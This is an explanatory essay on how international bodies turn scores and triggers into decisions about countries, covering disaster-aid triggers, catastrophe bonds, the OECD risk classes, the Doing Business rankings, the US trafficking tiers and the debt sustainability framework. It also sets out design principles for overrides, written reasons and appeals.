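# Human override and appeal of automated decisions in international administration

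## Scores, overrides and appeals in decisions about countries

On 24 October 2025 the forecast for Hurricane Melissa passed a danger threshold that the United Nations had set in advance for Cuba. Within four minutes the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which pays for urgent humanitarian work, released $4 million to five UN agencies and their partners for food, tents, water tanks and medical supplies. The hurricane reached Cuba five days later, on 29 October, according to CERF (2025).

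International organisations, and groups of governments acting together, make many decisions about countries in roughly the same way. They compute a number or category from data and attach a consequence to it, such as a grant, an insurance payout, the price of a loan or a place on a blacklist. Debt-risk ratings for low-income countries and drought insurance for governments both work like this. Diplomats draw up the UN's sanctions lists without a formula, but those listed face the same problem of getting a decision re-examined. Most of the publicly documented systems use fixed rules or ordinary statistics, and few use machine learning. Anyone designing or judging such a system needs to know how far officials can depart from the number and what a government can do when it thinks the number is wrong.

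In this section, a score is a number, rank or risk class that a model or formula gives to a country, person or project. The mechanical rating is the model's rating before any official changes it. A trigger is a measured threshold that, once crossed, produces a decision without further choice, as in Cuba. An override is an official's decision to depart from the score in a particular case. A waiver is an override that leaves the score unchanged but suspends its consequence, so a country might keep its bad rating and still get the loan.

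The affected state is the country whose money, access or standing the decision changes. An appeal is a request by the affected party that someone other than the first decision-maker re-examine the decision. Officials, not the affected party, start an override, so a system can allow one freely and not allow the other at all. Review means any re-examination of the decision, whether by override, appeal or court. The standard of review is how deeply the reviewer looks, which may be at the procedure only or also at the data, the model or the outcome.

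### Advice, default or trigger

Officials can treat a score as advice, as a default or as a trigger. If it is advice, they weigh it with other information and decide for themselves. If it is a default, it determines the outcome unless someone with authority overrides it. If it is a trigger, it determines the outcome and officials have no discretion.

CERF's response to Hurricane Melissa shows the difference between advice and a trigger, because the fund had trigger frameworks for Haiti and Cuba but none for Jamaica. It released $4 million for Haiti on 21 October, before the storm began to intensify rapidly. On 23 October analysts at OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, warned that Melissa would be a historic storm for Jamaica too, but CERF could only put the country on a watchlist. The hurricane struck on 28 October as the strongest ever recorded on the island. CERF then allocated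 $4 million to Jamaica in response to the damage, at least a week after it had released the same sum for Haiti. CERF maintains that the early warning still saved several days, which is plausible.

Triggers also tie up money, because the fund has to keep cash available for storms that may never come. By mid-November 2025, CERF had committed $124.7 million to 25 frameworks in 20 countries. It expected an income of about $410 million that year, its lowest in a decade.

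Officials also use scores as advice when they must ration aid. In Somalia, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, reaches about one in ten of the people in need. Its staff use HungerMap Live, a platform with predictive AI features, to help decide which communities to assist first and whether to send cash or treatment for malnutrition. allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026) reports that the tools pointed staff to Burhakaba district, where WFP then gave food assistance to 48,000 people. The platform's data can't replace assessment on the ground, and staff still choose the district.

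The typhoon plan for the Philippines shows how much can hide inside the word "trigger". Under OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework Philippines* (2025), either of two forecasts activates the plan at once, with up to $6 million of CERF money behind it:

- three to seven days before landfall, a storm that could exceed 177 km/h in sustained wind and is heading for one of three regions;
- at least 72 hours before landfall, a predicted number of destroyed houses that reaches the threshold for the region.

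The plan also has an "observational trigger" for a super typhoon with winds of 185 km/h or more that met neither test in time. This is not a trigger as defined above, because the wind speed is only advisory. The agencies still have to meet, review whatever information they have and reach a consensus.

Even a genuine trigger involves people. In a UN interview about Super Typhoon Fung-Wong, which Filipinos call Uwan, the OCHA official Hanna Paulose explains that CERF released nearly $6 million in November 2025 within two minutes of "confirming the activation". Somebody therefore confirmed it, but that person presumably had no say in whether the Philippines should have the money.

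Accounts differ on which measurement triggered the activation. Paulose attributes it to a forecast, three days before landfall, of winds above 185 km/h. WFP's *Anticipatory Action to mitigate the impacts of Super Typhoon Uwan* (2025) reports that the wind forecast met only the readiness threshold, on 5 November, and that a damage model triggered the activation on 6 November, four days before landfall. Nobody is likely to complain about the grounds for a payment, but a government that received nothing would want to know which measurement to dispute.

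### The OECD country risk classification

The clearest example of a default comes from export finance. When a company sells turbines on credit to a buyer abroad, an export credit agency, usually a public body in the seller's country, may insure or finance the sale. Governments could subsidise their exporters by charging too little for this. Eleven Participants, including the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union (counted as one), therefore agreed on minimum premiums that rise with the risk of the buyer's country. They meet within the framework of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich economies. About 140 countries receive a risk class each year. High-income OECD and euro-area countries do not, and most classified countries have no seat among the Participants.

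The classification has two steps. A statistical model, the Country Risk Assessment Model, first estimates how likely a country is to service its external debt. It uses export credit agencies' own experience of being paid, financial and economic data from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and World Bank governance indicators. Berne Union's *Country risk ratings in an age of geopolitical upheaval and climate change* describes models of this type as estimating the probability of default from historical data across many countries. Experts from the agencies then review each country's result and adjust it for what the model misses, such as a war. The outcome is a category from 0 (negligible risk) to 7.

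Under the OECD (2026) rules, the Participants must charge at least the new minimum within five working days of hearing about a reclassification. The price also depends on other factors, including the length of the credit and the quality of the individual buyer. For the worst risks in category 7, the Participants should in principle charge more than the minimum.

EKN's *OECD updates country risk assessment model*, from the Swedish export credit agency, states that the experts always have the final say. Johan Fredriksson, an analyst there, explains that "no mathematical model can completely cover the complexity of a single country." But the agencies noticed a growing gap between the model's results and the experts' classes, which could mean that the model was out of date or that the experts' judgments had drifted. The agencies revised the model, giving more weight to institutions and climate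 risk, and compared its results with several decades of actual defaults. They planned to use the new version from January 2024. Pascaline della Faille of Credendo, the Belgian agency that administers the model, expects a better model to need fewer adjustments. On that view, the overrides also show where the model goes wrong.

The affected state can see and contest much less. OECD's *Participants' Country risk classification* explains that the list of classes is public but the experts' deliberations are strictly confidential, in a procedure designed to keep politics out. A government can see its class but not the reasoning behind it, so it may not know whether it disagrees with the model or with the experts. The rules' article on the classification provides for yearly review by the experts but no hearing or appeal for the country concerned. The 2026 rule text lists three groups of indicators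 in the model, while the OECD's web page lists four. A finance ministry that relied on the rule text would miss the institutional indicators, which EKN's analyst considers the most important set in the revision.

The same rulebook also contains a far more rigid score. World Bank figures for national income per head, together with OECD membership, determine how much official support may go to costs in the buyer's own country. The limit is 40% of the contract value for high-income OECD countries and 50% for all others. A country moves from one group to the other only after its World Bank category has stayed the same for two years running. The Participants disregard any later correction to the World Bank's figures, but they can agree among themselves to change a country's category, and they undertake to consider a change favourably if an error comes to light in the same calendar year. This near-automatic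 formula therefore has an override for bad data, though again only the Participants can use it.

| System | What it measures | Who decides | What follows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD country risk classification (statistical model, then experts) | Likelihood that a country will service its external debt | Experts from export credit agencies | Minimum premium for export credits | OECD |
| OECD income category (fixed formula) | National income per head and OECD membership | The formula, unless the Participants agree on a change | Cap on support for local costs, 40% or 50% | OECD |
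| Guatemala drought framework (fixed threshold) | Rainfall forecasts and past data from the government's own institute | Nobody, once the forecast meets the threshold | $4 million released in July 2025 | CERF |
| Philippines typhoon framework (wind threshold and machine-learning model) | Forecast wind, or predicted number of destroyed houses | Nobody, if a forecast trigger is met; the agencies, for late super typhoons | Up to $6 million | OCHA |
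| HungerMap Live in Somalia (predictive AI) | Where hunger is and where it may worsen | WFP staff | Order in which communities get help | allAfrica |

### Why a government cannot simply go to court

A government that disputes its risk class has no obvious place to appeal, for reasons that have little to do with formulas. By contrast, a farmer who loses a subsidy because of a ministry's formula can usually ask a court to review the decision.

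The affected party in these decisions is a state. It has diplomats and sometimes a vote in the organisation, which an individual such as a farmer lacks, but the fair-hearing guarantees in human rights treaties protect people, not governments. The harm also spreads to others who had no part in the decision, such as a firm that pays more for its turbines.

Another obstacle is immunity, the rule that national courts will not hear a case against an international organisation, though it has weakened slightly. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* two workers complained to the European Court of Human Rights because German courts had refused, on grounds of immunity, to hear their labour claim against the European Space Agency. The Court ruled against them, but it first asked whether the refusal was proportionate, and it gave weight to the workers' possible remedies inside the agency and against the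 firms that had supplied their labour. An organisation that wants to keep its immunity therefore has a reason to build a decent complaints procedure. Because that reason rests on the rights of individuals, it gives little direct help to a state with a bad score.

There is also no general appeals court above the organisations. The International Court of Justice decides contentious cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so a government can't sue CERF or the World Bank there. With the OECD classification, it is hard even to identify a defendant, because the Participants call their arrangement a gentlemen's agreement and the OECD has only an administrative role.

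In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argue that much of what international bodies do is administration, rather than treaty-making or dispute settlement. Ministries and regulators do the same sort of work at home, where it comes with duties. Global administrative law is their name for the mechanisms, principles and practices that make international bodies accountable, through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review. They count networks of national officials, and national agencies that apply a shared international rule, as part of global administration. On that reading, it includes both the country risk experts and the agencies that charge the premiums.

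Kingsbury and colleagues had real but scattered evidence for global administrative law. In the *Shrimp/Turtle* case, the World Trade Organization's appeals body faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal chance to be heard. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, let governments comment before it put them on its list of non-cooperating countries. Outside tribunals, however, Kingsbury and colleagues found the practice of giving reasons "relatively thin". They left open how far any right of review extends, and they called the field embryonic. Many international lawyers also reject their starting point because they hold that administration belongs almost entirely to states. A government with a bad score can use global administrative law to argue its case, but it has an enforceable right only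 in some settings.

These duties may also fit a score poorly. *Upholding democracy amid the challenges of new technology*, an article in the *European Journal of International Law*, traces the old legal protection of international organisations to the trust they enjoyed after the Second World War. It argues that the remedies scholars have proposed since the 1990s rely on communication with those affected and are poorly suited to decisions that machines make from raw data. A government can submit a detailed comment, but a model that takes only debt and rainfall figures cannot use it. The objection is strongest against a pure trigger. Where experts adjust the result, as in the OECD system, they could read the comment if the procedure allowed it.

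### How much of this is AI

Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’*, distinguish governance of AI from governance by AI, which people tend to discuss under one name. Governance of AI means the rules and institutions that steer how AI is developed and used, such as the European Union's AI Act. Governance by AI means that an institution uses AI to govern, for instance to process data or detect fraud. An international body that uses a learned model to help decide who gets a grant is engaged in governance by AI.

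Erman and Furendal judge legitimacy by a chain of authorisation. Citizens directly authorise some bodies, such as a parliament, and those bodies delegate limited tasks to others, such as a benefits office. A delegated body may in principle use AI on a fixed set of questions within an existing legal framework, subject to practical doubts about accuracy, fairness and whether anyone can explain the result. An AI system could not be the ultimate source of authority, because the people bound by the rules have to set the aims themselves. One might object that voters could authorise a machine just as they authorise members of parliament, but Erman and Furendal answer that this assumes someone has already set the agenda.

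Country scores can fail the test even when no AI is involved. A state outside the Participants never delegated anything to the OECD's risk experts, so no chain of delegation connects its citizens to those experts. Replacing the statistical model with a neural network would not change this.

The UN system's use of AI is growing fast from a modest base. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts 406 AI projects across the system in 2023 and 729 in 2024. These include climate models and education schemes, so the total is a poor guide to the use of AI in decisions about countries. Smith (2026), in *UN agencies embrace AI as budgets fall and staff demand rises*, reports that agencies are using more AI as their budgets are cut.

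Most of the humanitarian examples from 2026 assist staff. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes an AI assistant from the UN refugee agency that helps lawyers find refugees' rights under a particular country's law. A UN initiative called Disha uses AI on anonymised mobile phone data to spot where people are fleeing, and on satellite images to assess damaged buildings. Officials still make the decisions, but these tools can shape what they believe about a country.

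No public record shows an AI system acting alone to sanction a state or cut off its funding. The closest documented case is the typhoon trigger in the Philippines, which releases money rather than withholding it. The data team of the Netherlands Red Cross, 510, developed the machine-learning damage model behind the trigger. The Netherlands Red Cross's *Typhoon impact model* (2022) explains how the model uses forecasts of a storm's track and rainfall to predict the share of houses in each municipality that will be severely damaged. The document also summarises a peer review of the trigger, so outsiders examined the model itself as well as its results.

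A trigger that pays can still fail a country by not activating when losses occur. The chance that its measurement does not match the loss on the ground is called basis risk, and in the Philippines part of that risk comes from the storm forecast. *Impact-based forecasting for anticipatory action to typhoons in the Philippines*, from the UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR), points out that the model can be no better than the forecast it receives. Some typhoons intensify so quickly that the forecast 72 hours out misses them, and the agencies need at least 72 hours to start work. After a run of cyclones in 2024, OCHA reviewed the framework and brought the observational trigger into the activation process, which returns the decision for those storms to people in a meeting.

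## How far a score should bind the officials who use it

Few systems combine a trigger with a meeting of officials, as the Philippine typhoon plan does. Designers usually decide early whether a score will be advice, a default or a trigger, and then accept the errors that come with that choice. A trigger fails when its measurement misses something important. Officials with discretion can miss things too, but their worst documented failures happened because somebody powerful wanted a different answer.

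One argument for binding officials to a score is speed. If the parties agree on the measurement and the sum before a disaster, nobody has to assess damage or look for donors afterwards. A rule also gives two countries with the same figures the same result, even if only one of them has influence on the board. And it protects officials from political pressure, because a minister gains little by calling someone whose only job is to confirm that a storm crossed the threshold. This protection is limited, because people choose the thresholds and supply the data, and governments can lobby them instead.

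But a formula uses only the inputs its designers chose. If a government signed a peace agreement last month, last year's statistics won't reflect it. Rare events are a bigger problem, because designers calibrate formulas on past cases and may have few that resemble the present one. Partly for these reasons, staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank can depart from a model's debt rating, although experiments raise doubts about how often human reviewers spot a model's errors. Models also can't settle some choices, such as whether a donor should cut off a government that abuses its people if the cut would also hurt those people. A formula can give each concern a weight, but somebody has to choose the weights, and the right ones can't be determined by collecting more data.

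A default looks like a sensible compromise. How much it binds officials depends on how hard it is to depart from. If they override it every week without explaining why, it is advice in practice, even if it is formally a default.

### Jamaica's catastrophe bond

A catastrophe bond is a kind of insurance that investors provide. They hand over their money at the start and earn a high return on it. If a disaster meets the agreed terms, they lose some or all of the money and the insured government gets it. Jamaica has bought this cover through the World Bank since 2021. Donors paid for the first bond, and Jamaica paid for the second, which began in 2024 and provides $150 million of cover over four hurricane seasons.

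The trigger is a fixed rule with no AI in it. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) describes the mechanism, which works in four steps:

1. The terms lay a grid of 19 boxes over the island and the surrounding waters. Each box has a threshold for central pressure, the air pressure in the middle of the storm. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds.
2. After a storm, a private firm acting as calculation agent takes the storm's path and pressure from the US National Hurricane Center.
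3. If the path crosses a box while the pressure is below that box's threshold, a payment is due.
4. The payment starts at 30% of the cover and rises to 100% as the pressure falls.

At no point does anyone ask how much damage the storm did.

Hurricane Beryl passed just south of Jamaica in July 2024 and caused damage and losses of roughly $200 million. The authorities declared the whole island a disaster area, as Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) reported, but Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid nothing. According to an investors' note quoted by Insurance Journal (2024), Beryl crossed six of the bond's 19 boxes, but its pressure did not fall low enough in any of them to trigger a payout. The trade site Artemis counted only two boxes, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars, and also concluded that the pressure had stayed too high. Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl*,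 an analysis for the Centre for Disaster Protection, calculates that a path 15 km further north, or a pressure 10 millibars lower, would have brought Jamaica at least $45 million.

Critics thought the bond was badly designed. In *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024), the Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the World Bank and the IMF, called the conditions extremely specific and pointed out that investors in such bonds were earning about 15% a year. The V20, a group of finance ministers from climate-vulnerable countries, wanted more flexible terms.

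The dispute is about whether Beryl was a case of basis risk, a mismatch between measurement and loss. Meenan thinks it was not, because a trigger can measure a storm correctly and still be set at a level the storm doesn't reach. Jamaica had bought cover for losses expected about once in 42 years. Beryl was roughly its fifth most damaging storm in 25 years, which makes it a one-in-five-year event, though Meenan concedes that the record is short. The finance ministry had also said publicly that it did not expect every storm to trigger every instrument. For smaller disasters it had reserves, a regional insurance scheme that paid $26.9 million after Beryl, and a $207 million credit line that it seems not to have used.

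The argument from frequency is convincing. The argument from the other instruments is weaker, because Jamaica would have had to repay the credit line, and Meenan accepts that other payouts do not by themselves show that this trigger worked. By the same reasoning, if Beryl had passed 15 km further north and done only slightly more damage, the bond would have paid $45 million for a loss that was arguably too small to justify it. That would also have been basis risk, but in Jamaica's favour, so its government would not have complained.

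Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. This time the calculation agent, AIR Worldwide, found that the storm's pressure and path qualified for the bond's full $150 million payout, the World Bank (2025) announced on 7 November. The confirmation came nine days after landfall, and Jamaica did not have to negotiate or prove its losses.

Jamaica renewed the cover in May 2026 and raised it to $200 million. The modelled chance of some payout in a given year is now 3.86%, up from 2.34% for the 2024 bond, although part of the rise may come from a change of modelling firm. This kind of certainty is expensive, since investors earn a margin of 6.75% a year for bearing an expected loss of 2.48%.

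Letting an official order a payment after a near miss would probably make the cover more expensive. Investors would charge more for the risk of such a payment, and some would not invest. Changing the payment schedule would be better. Under the present terms, a difference of one millibar can change the payment by 30% of the cover. If payments started at a few per cent, near misses would matter much less, though Jamaica would pay a higher premium.

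### The World Bank's pandemic bond

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa, when money to contain the outbreak had arrived slowly. Part of the facility was insurance. In 2017 the Bank sold bonds and similar contracts to investors, with donor countries paying the premiums, and the poorest countries would receive the money if an epidemic met the terms. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus. All of them had to hold together:

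- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- there were at least 250 cases on a rolling count, and 250 deaths in the Bank's client countries;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of the cases;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- cases in the client countries were growing exponentially, by AIR Worldwide's calculation.

COVID-19 met the last condition, growth, on 31 March 2020. But AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data from the World Health Organization for each calculation, so it could not report the result until 16 April. On 27 April a steering body divided $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. The Bank had transferred all of it by 30 September.

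By Artemis's figures, reported cases in the poorest countries rose more than sevenfold, from 4,653 when the growth condition was met to 35,195 on 24 April, before any money was allocated. The Bank replied that these countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the epidemic met the conditions, so the money could still reach them early in their own epidemics. That is partly fair, but reported cases are a poor guide where few people can get a test. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) called the whole mechanism slow and complicated.

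The more serious problem was that the conditions were met only once there was proof that containment had failed. The facility existed to help contain outbreaks, which is cheapest before cases grow exponentially. The conditions defined a pandemic in a way that suited investors, who wanted to know when they would lose their money, but did not suit a health ministry. The trigger was not the only problem, since the longest delay, up to five months, came after the steering body had allocated the money.

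The same facility also had a cash window, which the steering body controlled at its discretion. It released $11.4 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019 for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with transfers within days of approval. The insurance paid nothing for the second outbreak, which killed more than 2,000 people. The steering body was therefore quicker than the formula, but it had less money to give, and its only voting members were the donors, Australia, Germany and Japan. In total, the insurance paid out more than the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums. The Bank let it lapse in July 2020.

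### How officials changed the Doing Business rankings

Doing Business was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Staff collected data such as the time it took to start a firm or pay taxes, and a fixed formula turned it into scores and ranks. Governments cared about the results, and some complained to the Bank's leaders when they did badly.

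In a report for the Bank's board, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the law firm WilmerHale reconstructed what happened to China's rank in October 2017. The finished Doing Business report put China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. At the time, the Bank was negotiating with its member governments for more capital, and China was important to the talks.

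The day after a team leader approved the report for printing, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. China would have risen to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. The next idea was to use the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of a weighted average, but the same change would have raised other countries too. Finally, a few team leaders searched for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly a point, and its rank returned to 78th.

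One of the changes gave China more credit for a law on secured lending. Experts disagreed about that law, so the new figure was defensible on its own, and this made the method effective. The officials adjusted the inputs until the formula gave the rank they needed, without ever overriding the score, so readers saw what looked like an untouched mechanical rating.

The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct. *World Bank kills business climate report after ethics probe* (2021) reported that Georgieva, who headed the IMF by the time the findings came out, said she disagreed with them "fundamentally".

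In the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would overtake Jordan as the country that had improved most. Jordan lost first place though its own data had not changed, so a Jordanian official who checked the country's figures would have found nothing wrong. Staff also left out three Azerbaijani reforms they had already confirmed. The senior official behind that decision defended it because he suspected the government of influencing the private firms that supplied the data. He may have been right, and a manipulated input is a good reason for an override, but the team had no written procedure for one. When employees objected to a late change of method in the same edition, none of them could point to a written rule that forbade it, and many feared for their jobs.

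The irregularities became known only after someone reported them internally in June 2020. The World Bank paused the next edition, began a series of audits, and abandoned the ranking in September 2021.

### The US trafficking tiers

The US State Department has graded governments on their efforts against human trafficking every year since 2001. Tier 1 governments meet the minimum standards in American law. Tier 2 governments fall short but are making significant efforts, and those that need special scrutiny go on the Tier 2 Watch List. Tier 3 governments fall short and are not making significant efforts. Officials assign the tiers without a model, by judging each country against criteria in the law. A tier is therefore not strictly a score, but consequences follow from it much as they would from a score.

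Under Section 7107 of Title 22 of the US Code, the president can withhold non-humanitarian, non-trade-related aid from a Tier 3 country for the next fiscal year. If the country's government received no aid of this kind the year before, it also loses American funding for its officials to join educational and cultural exchanges. The president also instructs the US representatives at the IMF and the development banks to vote against loans to the country, with exceptions such as humanitarian assistance.

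The president may waive all or part of these funding restrictions at any time if the money would serve the purposes of the law or is otherwise in the national interest. The country stays in Tier 3 even if the president grants a waiver. The president must grant a waiver where necessary to avoid significant adverse effects on vulnerable people, including women and children.

The law also contains one automatic downgrade, which moves a country to Tier 3 after two years in a row on the Watch List. The president can delay the downgrade for up to a year if the country's government has a written plan that would amount to significant efforts and is putting enough resources into it. The statute's term for this delay is also "waiver", but it changes the tier itself, so it works as an ordinary override.

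In August 2015 Reuters reported that the State Department's own trafficking experts had disagreed with its diplomats over 17 countries that year and had lost 14 of the disputes, though they normally won more than half. The experts had wanted to keep Malaysia in Tier 3, partly because its trafficking convictions had fallen from nine to three in a year. Senior officials moved it up to the Watch List. Congress had just barred fast-track approval of trade deals with Tier 3 countries, and the Obama administration wanted Malaysia in its Pacific trade pact. Cuba also left Tier 3, in the month that Washington and Havana reopened their embassies, and China was not downgraded, although the experts had recommended it.

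Reuters relied largely on unnamed sources, and the State Department denied that politics had influenced the ratings. The pattern is still hard to explain without political influence. Some diplomats privately defended the ratings, saying that the experts were being purists and that open channels to difficult governments and trade deals that lift people out of poverty also matter. They may be right, but officials can act on those concerns by waiving the consequences of a bad rating without changing the rating.

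The department once made this decision differently. John Miller, who ran the trafficking office from 2002 to 2006, told Reuters that by 2004 his office set the tiers and that diplomats who objected had to appeal to the deputy secretary of state, who "rarely overruled" him. Miller is not a neutral source on his own success. Still, if the experts' rating stands until a senior official overturns it, the people with the diplomatic interest have to make the case for changing it.

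Outsiders could learn little from the published reports. *Human Trafficking* (2016), by GAO, Congress's auditor, examined the entries for 82 countries that had changed tier in 2015 or 2016 and found that most did not clearly explain why. Until September 2016, the department had also failed to publish its evidence for delaying automatic downgrades in reports going back to 2014.

The law is now stricter. When officials decide whether a government is making significant efforts, they must count only concrete actions and ignore its promises. Counting promises had been one of the experts' complaints about Malaysia. The law also requires a detailed explanation for every change of tier. But *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report* (Weber, O'Regan and Rosen 2019), an analysis for Congress, warns that changes meant to make the ratings more credible have also made the process more complicated,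 and that governments may come to see the standards as inconsistent.

Rules about reasons also need staff to apply them. The 2025 Trafficking in Persons Report appeared nearly three months late, after the State Department had laid off most of the office that prepares it, according to Lewis and Brunnstrom. It put Brazil and South Africa on the Watch List when there was tension between their governments and the Trump administration. The timing proves nothing by itself but is bound to raise suspicion. The 2026 report was due by 30 June and came out on 8 October (U.S. Department of State, *Release of the 2026 Trafficking in Persons Report*, 2026).

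The president's decision on that report bears the date 20 November 2026, and the government published it on 2 December. It covers 20 Tier 3 countries or jurisdictions. EconoTimes' *U.S. Restricts FY 2027 Aid and Lending Over Trafficking Standards* (2026) lists the restrictions and waivers, which sort into four groups:

| Treatment for fiscal year 2027 | Countries or jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Restrictions with no waiver | Burma (Myanmar), China, Cuba, Hong Kong, Iran, Macau, Nicaragua, North Korea |
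| Restrictions with a partial waiver | Afghanistan, Belarus, Chad, Eritrea, Republic of the Congo, Russia, South Sudan, Sudan, Venezuela |
| All restrictions waived | Cambodia, Laos |
| Separate terms, with exchange funding preserved | Sint Maarten |

Eleven of the 20 therefore received at least one waiver, so the tier alone is a poor guide to what a government will lose. The published reasons don't help much either. The previous year's text, the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination With Respect to the Efforts of Foreign Governments* (2025), waived all restrictions for Cambodia, Laos, Papua New Guinea, Sudan and Syria in a single sentence that repeats the wording of the law. A year later Sudan kept only the waiver on loans. In both years the detailed justification went to Congress in a separate memorandum.

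### Graduation from cheap loans

Too much discretion can also harm countries that have no part in the decision. The World Bank gives the poorest countries grants or loans on very generous terms through the International Development Association (IDA). As countries grow richer, they are supposed to move to its other main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), which charges more. In *A Better Outcome for the Poorest*, from the Center for Global Development, a research institute, Martínez (2026) argues that this process is too flexible, so better-off countries stay eligible for IDA support for too long and the poorest have to share limited funds with them while aid budgets shrink.

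Martínez wants a more rules-based policy with clearer milestones, instead of one that leaves much of the initiative to the borrower. Rules are sensible here because a government naturally prefers cheap loans and the Bank has little reason to challenge a client. The danger is that a country could cross an income line and see its borrowing costs jump just before a bad harvest. Martínez also proposes loans on intermediate terms for countries in transition, which would make the increase more gradual, and a less conservative view at the IBRD of which countries are creditworthy.

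### Choosing how tightly to bind

A designer can start with how fast the harm occurs. A hurricane does its damage in a day and people need help within the week, so an automatic trigger can be justified despite its drawbacks. Graduation takes years, so there is time for someone to examine the facts. A fast decision at one stage helps little if the money then waits for months at the next, as it did in the pandemic facility.

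How far a score should bind officials also depends on whether a wrong decision can be reversed. If a storm trigger pays a country that suffered little damage, donors or investors lose some money, but if a rule cuts off a health programme, patients may die before an official corrects the mistake. It is therefore safer to require officials to provide support than to require them to withdraw it. The trafficking law's compulsory waiver for vulnerable people follows the same logic.

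The next test is how well the measurement tracks the aim. A storm's central pressure indicates wind damage reasonably well but flooding less well. Designers can run a proposed trigger against past disasters and count the payments it would have missed and those it would have made needlessly. If the record is poor or very short, they should use the score as advice or keep a human fallback for the cases it misses. Malawi's government needed such a fallback when the model behind its drought insurance at first showed no payment due.

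Finally, where an institution stands to gain from distorting a result, its discretion should be narrow or should belong to someone else. In the Jamaican bond, both sides would like to distort the result, in opposite directions, so they leave the calculation to a third party using a public agency's data. At the World Bank in 2017, the people with power over the ranking were also raising capital from the governments it ranked.

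These tests can conflict, as they do for the trafficking tiers. Traffickers hide what they do, so the data are too weak for a formula, but the temptation to bend the ratings is strong. In such a case, the best available design is probably to let the experts' rating stand by default unless a senior official openly overrides it.

### Safeguards on political override

Some political overrides are legitimate. A president may have good reason to keep paying for health care in South Sudan whatever its government has done about trafficking. The aim is to make overrides visible enough that someone can challenge the bad ones.

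The official should give written reasons specific to the country. A useful reason identifies a fact the score left out or a value that outweighs the score. "Otherwise in the national interest" does neither, because it would fit any country on the list.

One named person should take the decision. In the Doing Business case, the team heard that its instructions came from "senior management", and investigators had to work out who was involved from building access records and email times.

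The institution should then publish the final rating beside the original one. The State Department keeps its trafficking experts' recommendations internal, so Reuters needed more than a dozen sources to find out about 14 overruled ratings. If the annual report had listed both ratings, any reader could have seen which ones were overruled.

A serious objection to publishing both is that experts who expect publication may soften their ratings or attract lobbyists. The OECD's country risk experts keep their deliberations secret to keep politics out. Delaying publication would address much of this problem. Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank keep draft rankings within the team until they were final, and that it consider giving outside researchers the underlying data afterwards. Experts could then work in private, and others could still check the result.

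They also recommended stronger safeguards on late changes to the data and regular outside audits. An institution that regulates overrides also needs both, with a record of each late change and who asked for it. Without them, an official unwilling to sign an override can have the inputs changed instead, as the Bank's staff did with China's data.

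## How officials override debt-risk ratings for low-income countries

IMF and World Bank staff can override their model's rating of a poor country's debt risk, but their rules require them to flag the change and justify it in writing. This probably makes their joint Debt Sustainability Framework for Low-Income Countries the best-documented override system in international administration. The two institutions introduced the framework in 2005 and last revised it in 2017. It covers countries that qualify for cheap loans or grants from either institution, and staff should analyse each country at least once a year. The model uses ordinary regressions, not machine learning.

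### From debt figures to a mechanical rating

Staff start with the country's debt-carrying capacity, meaning how much debt it can probably service without getting into trouble. They measure this with a composite indicator. Henning (2026), in *Getting Debt Sustainability Analysis Right*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the weights as follows:

- 45% for the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment, the World Bank's grade for a country's policies and institutions;
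- 20% for the country's own economic growth;
- 15% for its foreign-exchange reserves;
- 10% for remittances, the money its migrants send home, as a share of the economy;
- 10% for world economic growth.

These shares can only be approximate, because the formula includes reserves both as a plain figure and squared, as the IMF's *Review of Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* shows. The formula's result puts the country in a weak, medium or strong class.

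The mechanical rating already contains a good deal of human judgment before anyone overrides it. Its largest component is based on grades from one to six that World Bank staff give each country on 16 criteria, ranging from debt management to gender equality. Henning doubts that about half of these criteria have much bearing on debt.

The class determines how much debt is too much. Economists derived most of the thresholds from probit regressions, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no event such as a debt crisis. In simplified form, the calculation is:

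probability of distress = Φ(a + b × debt indicator − c × composite indicator)

Here Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the economists estimate a, b and c from past cases. They then decide what probability is too high and calculate the debt level that produces it. A higher composite indicator lowers the probability, so a country in the strong class can owe more before it reaches the threshold. Stricter thresholds would catch more crises but also raise more false alarms.

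| Debt indicator | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| External debt (present value), % of GDP | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| External debt (present value), % of exports | 140 | 180 | 240 |
| External debt service, % of exports | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| External debt service, % of government revenue | 14 | 18 | 23 |
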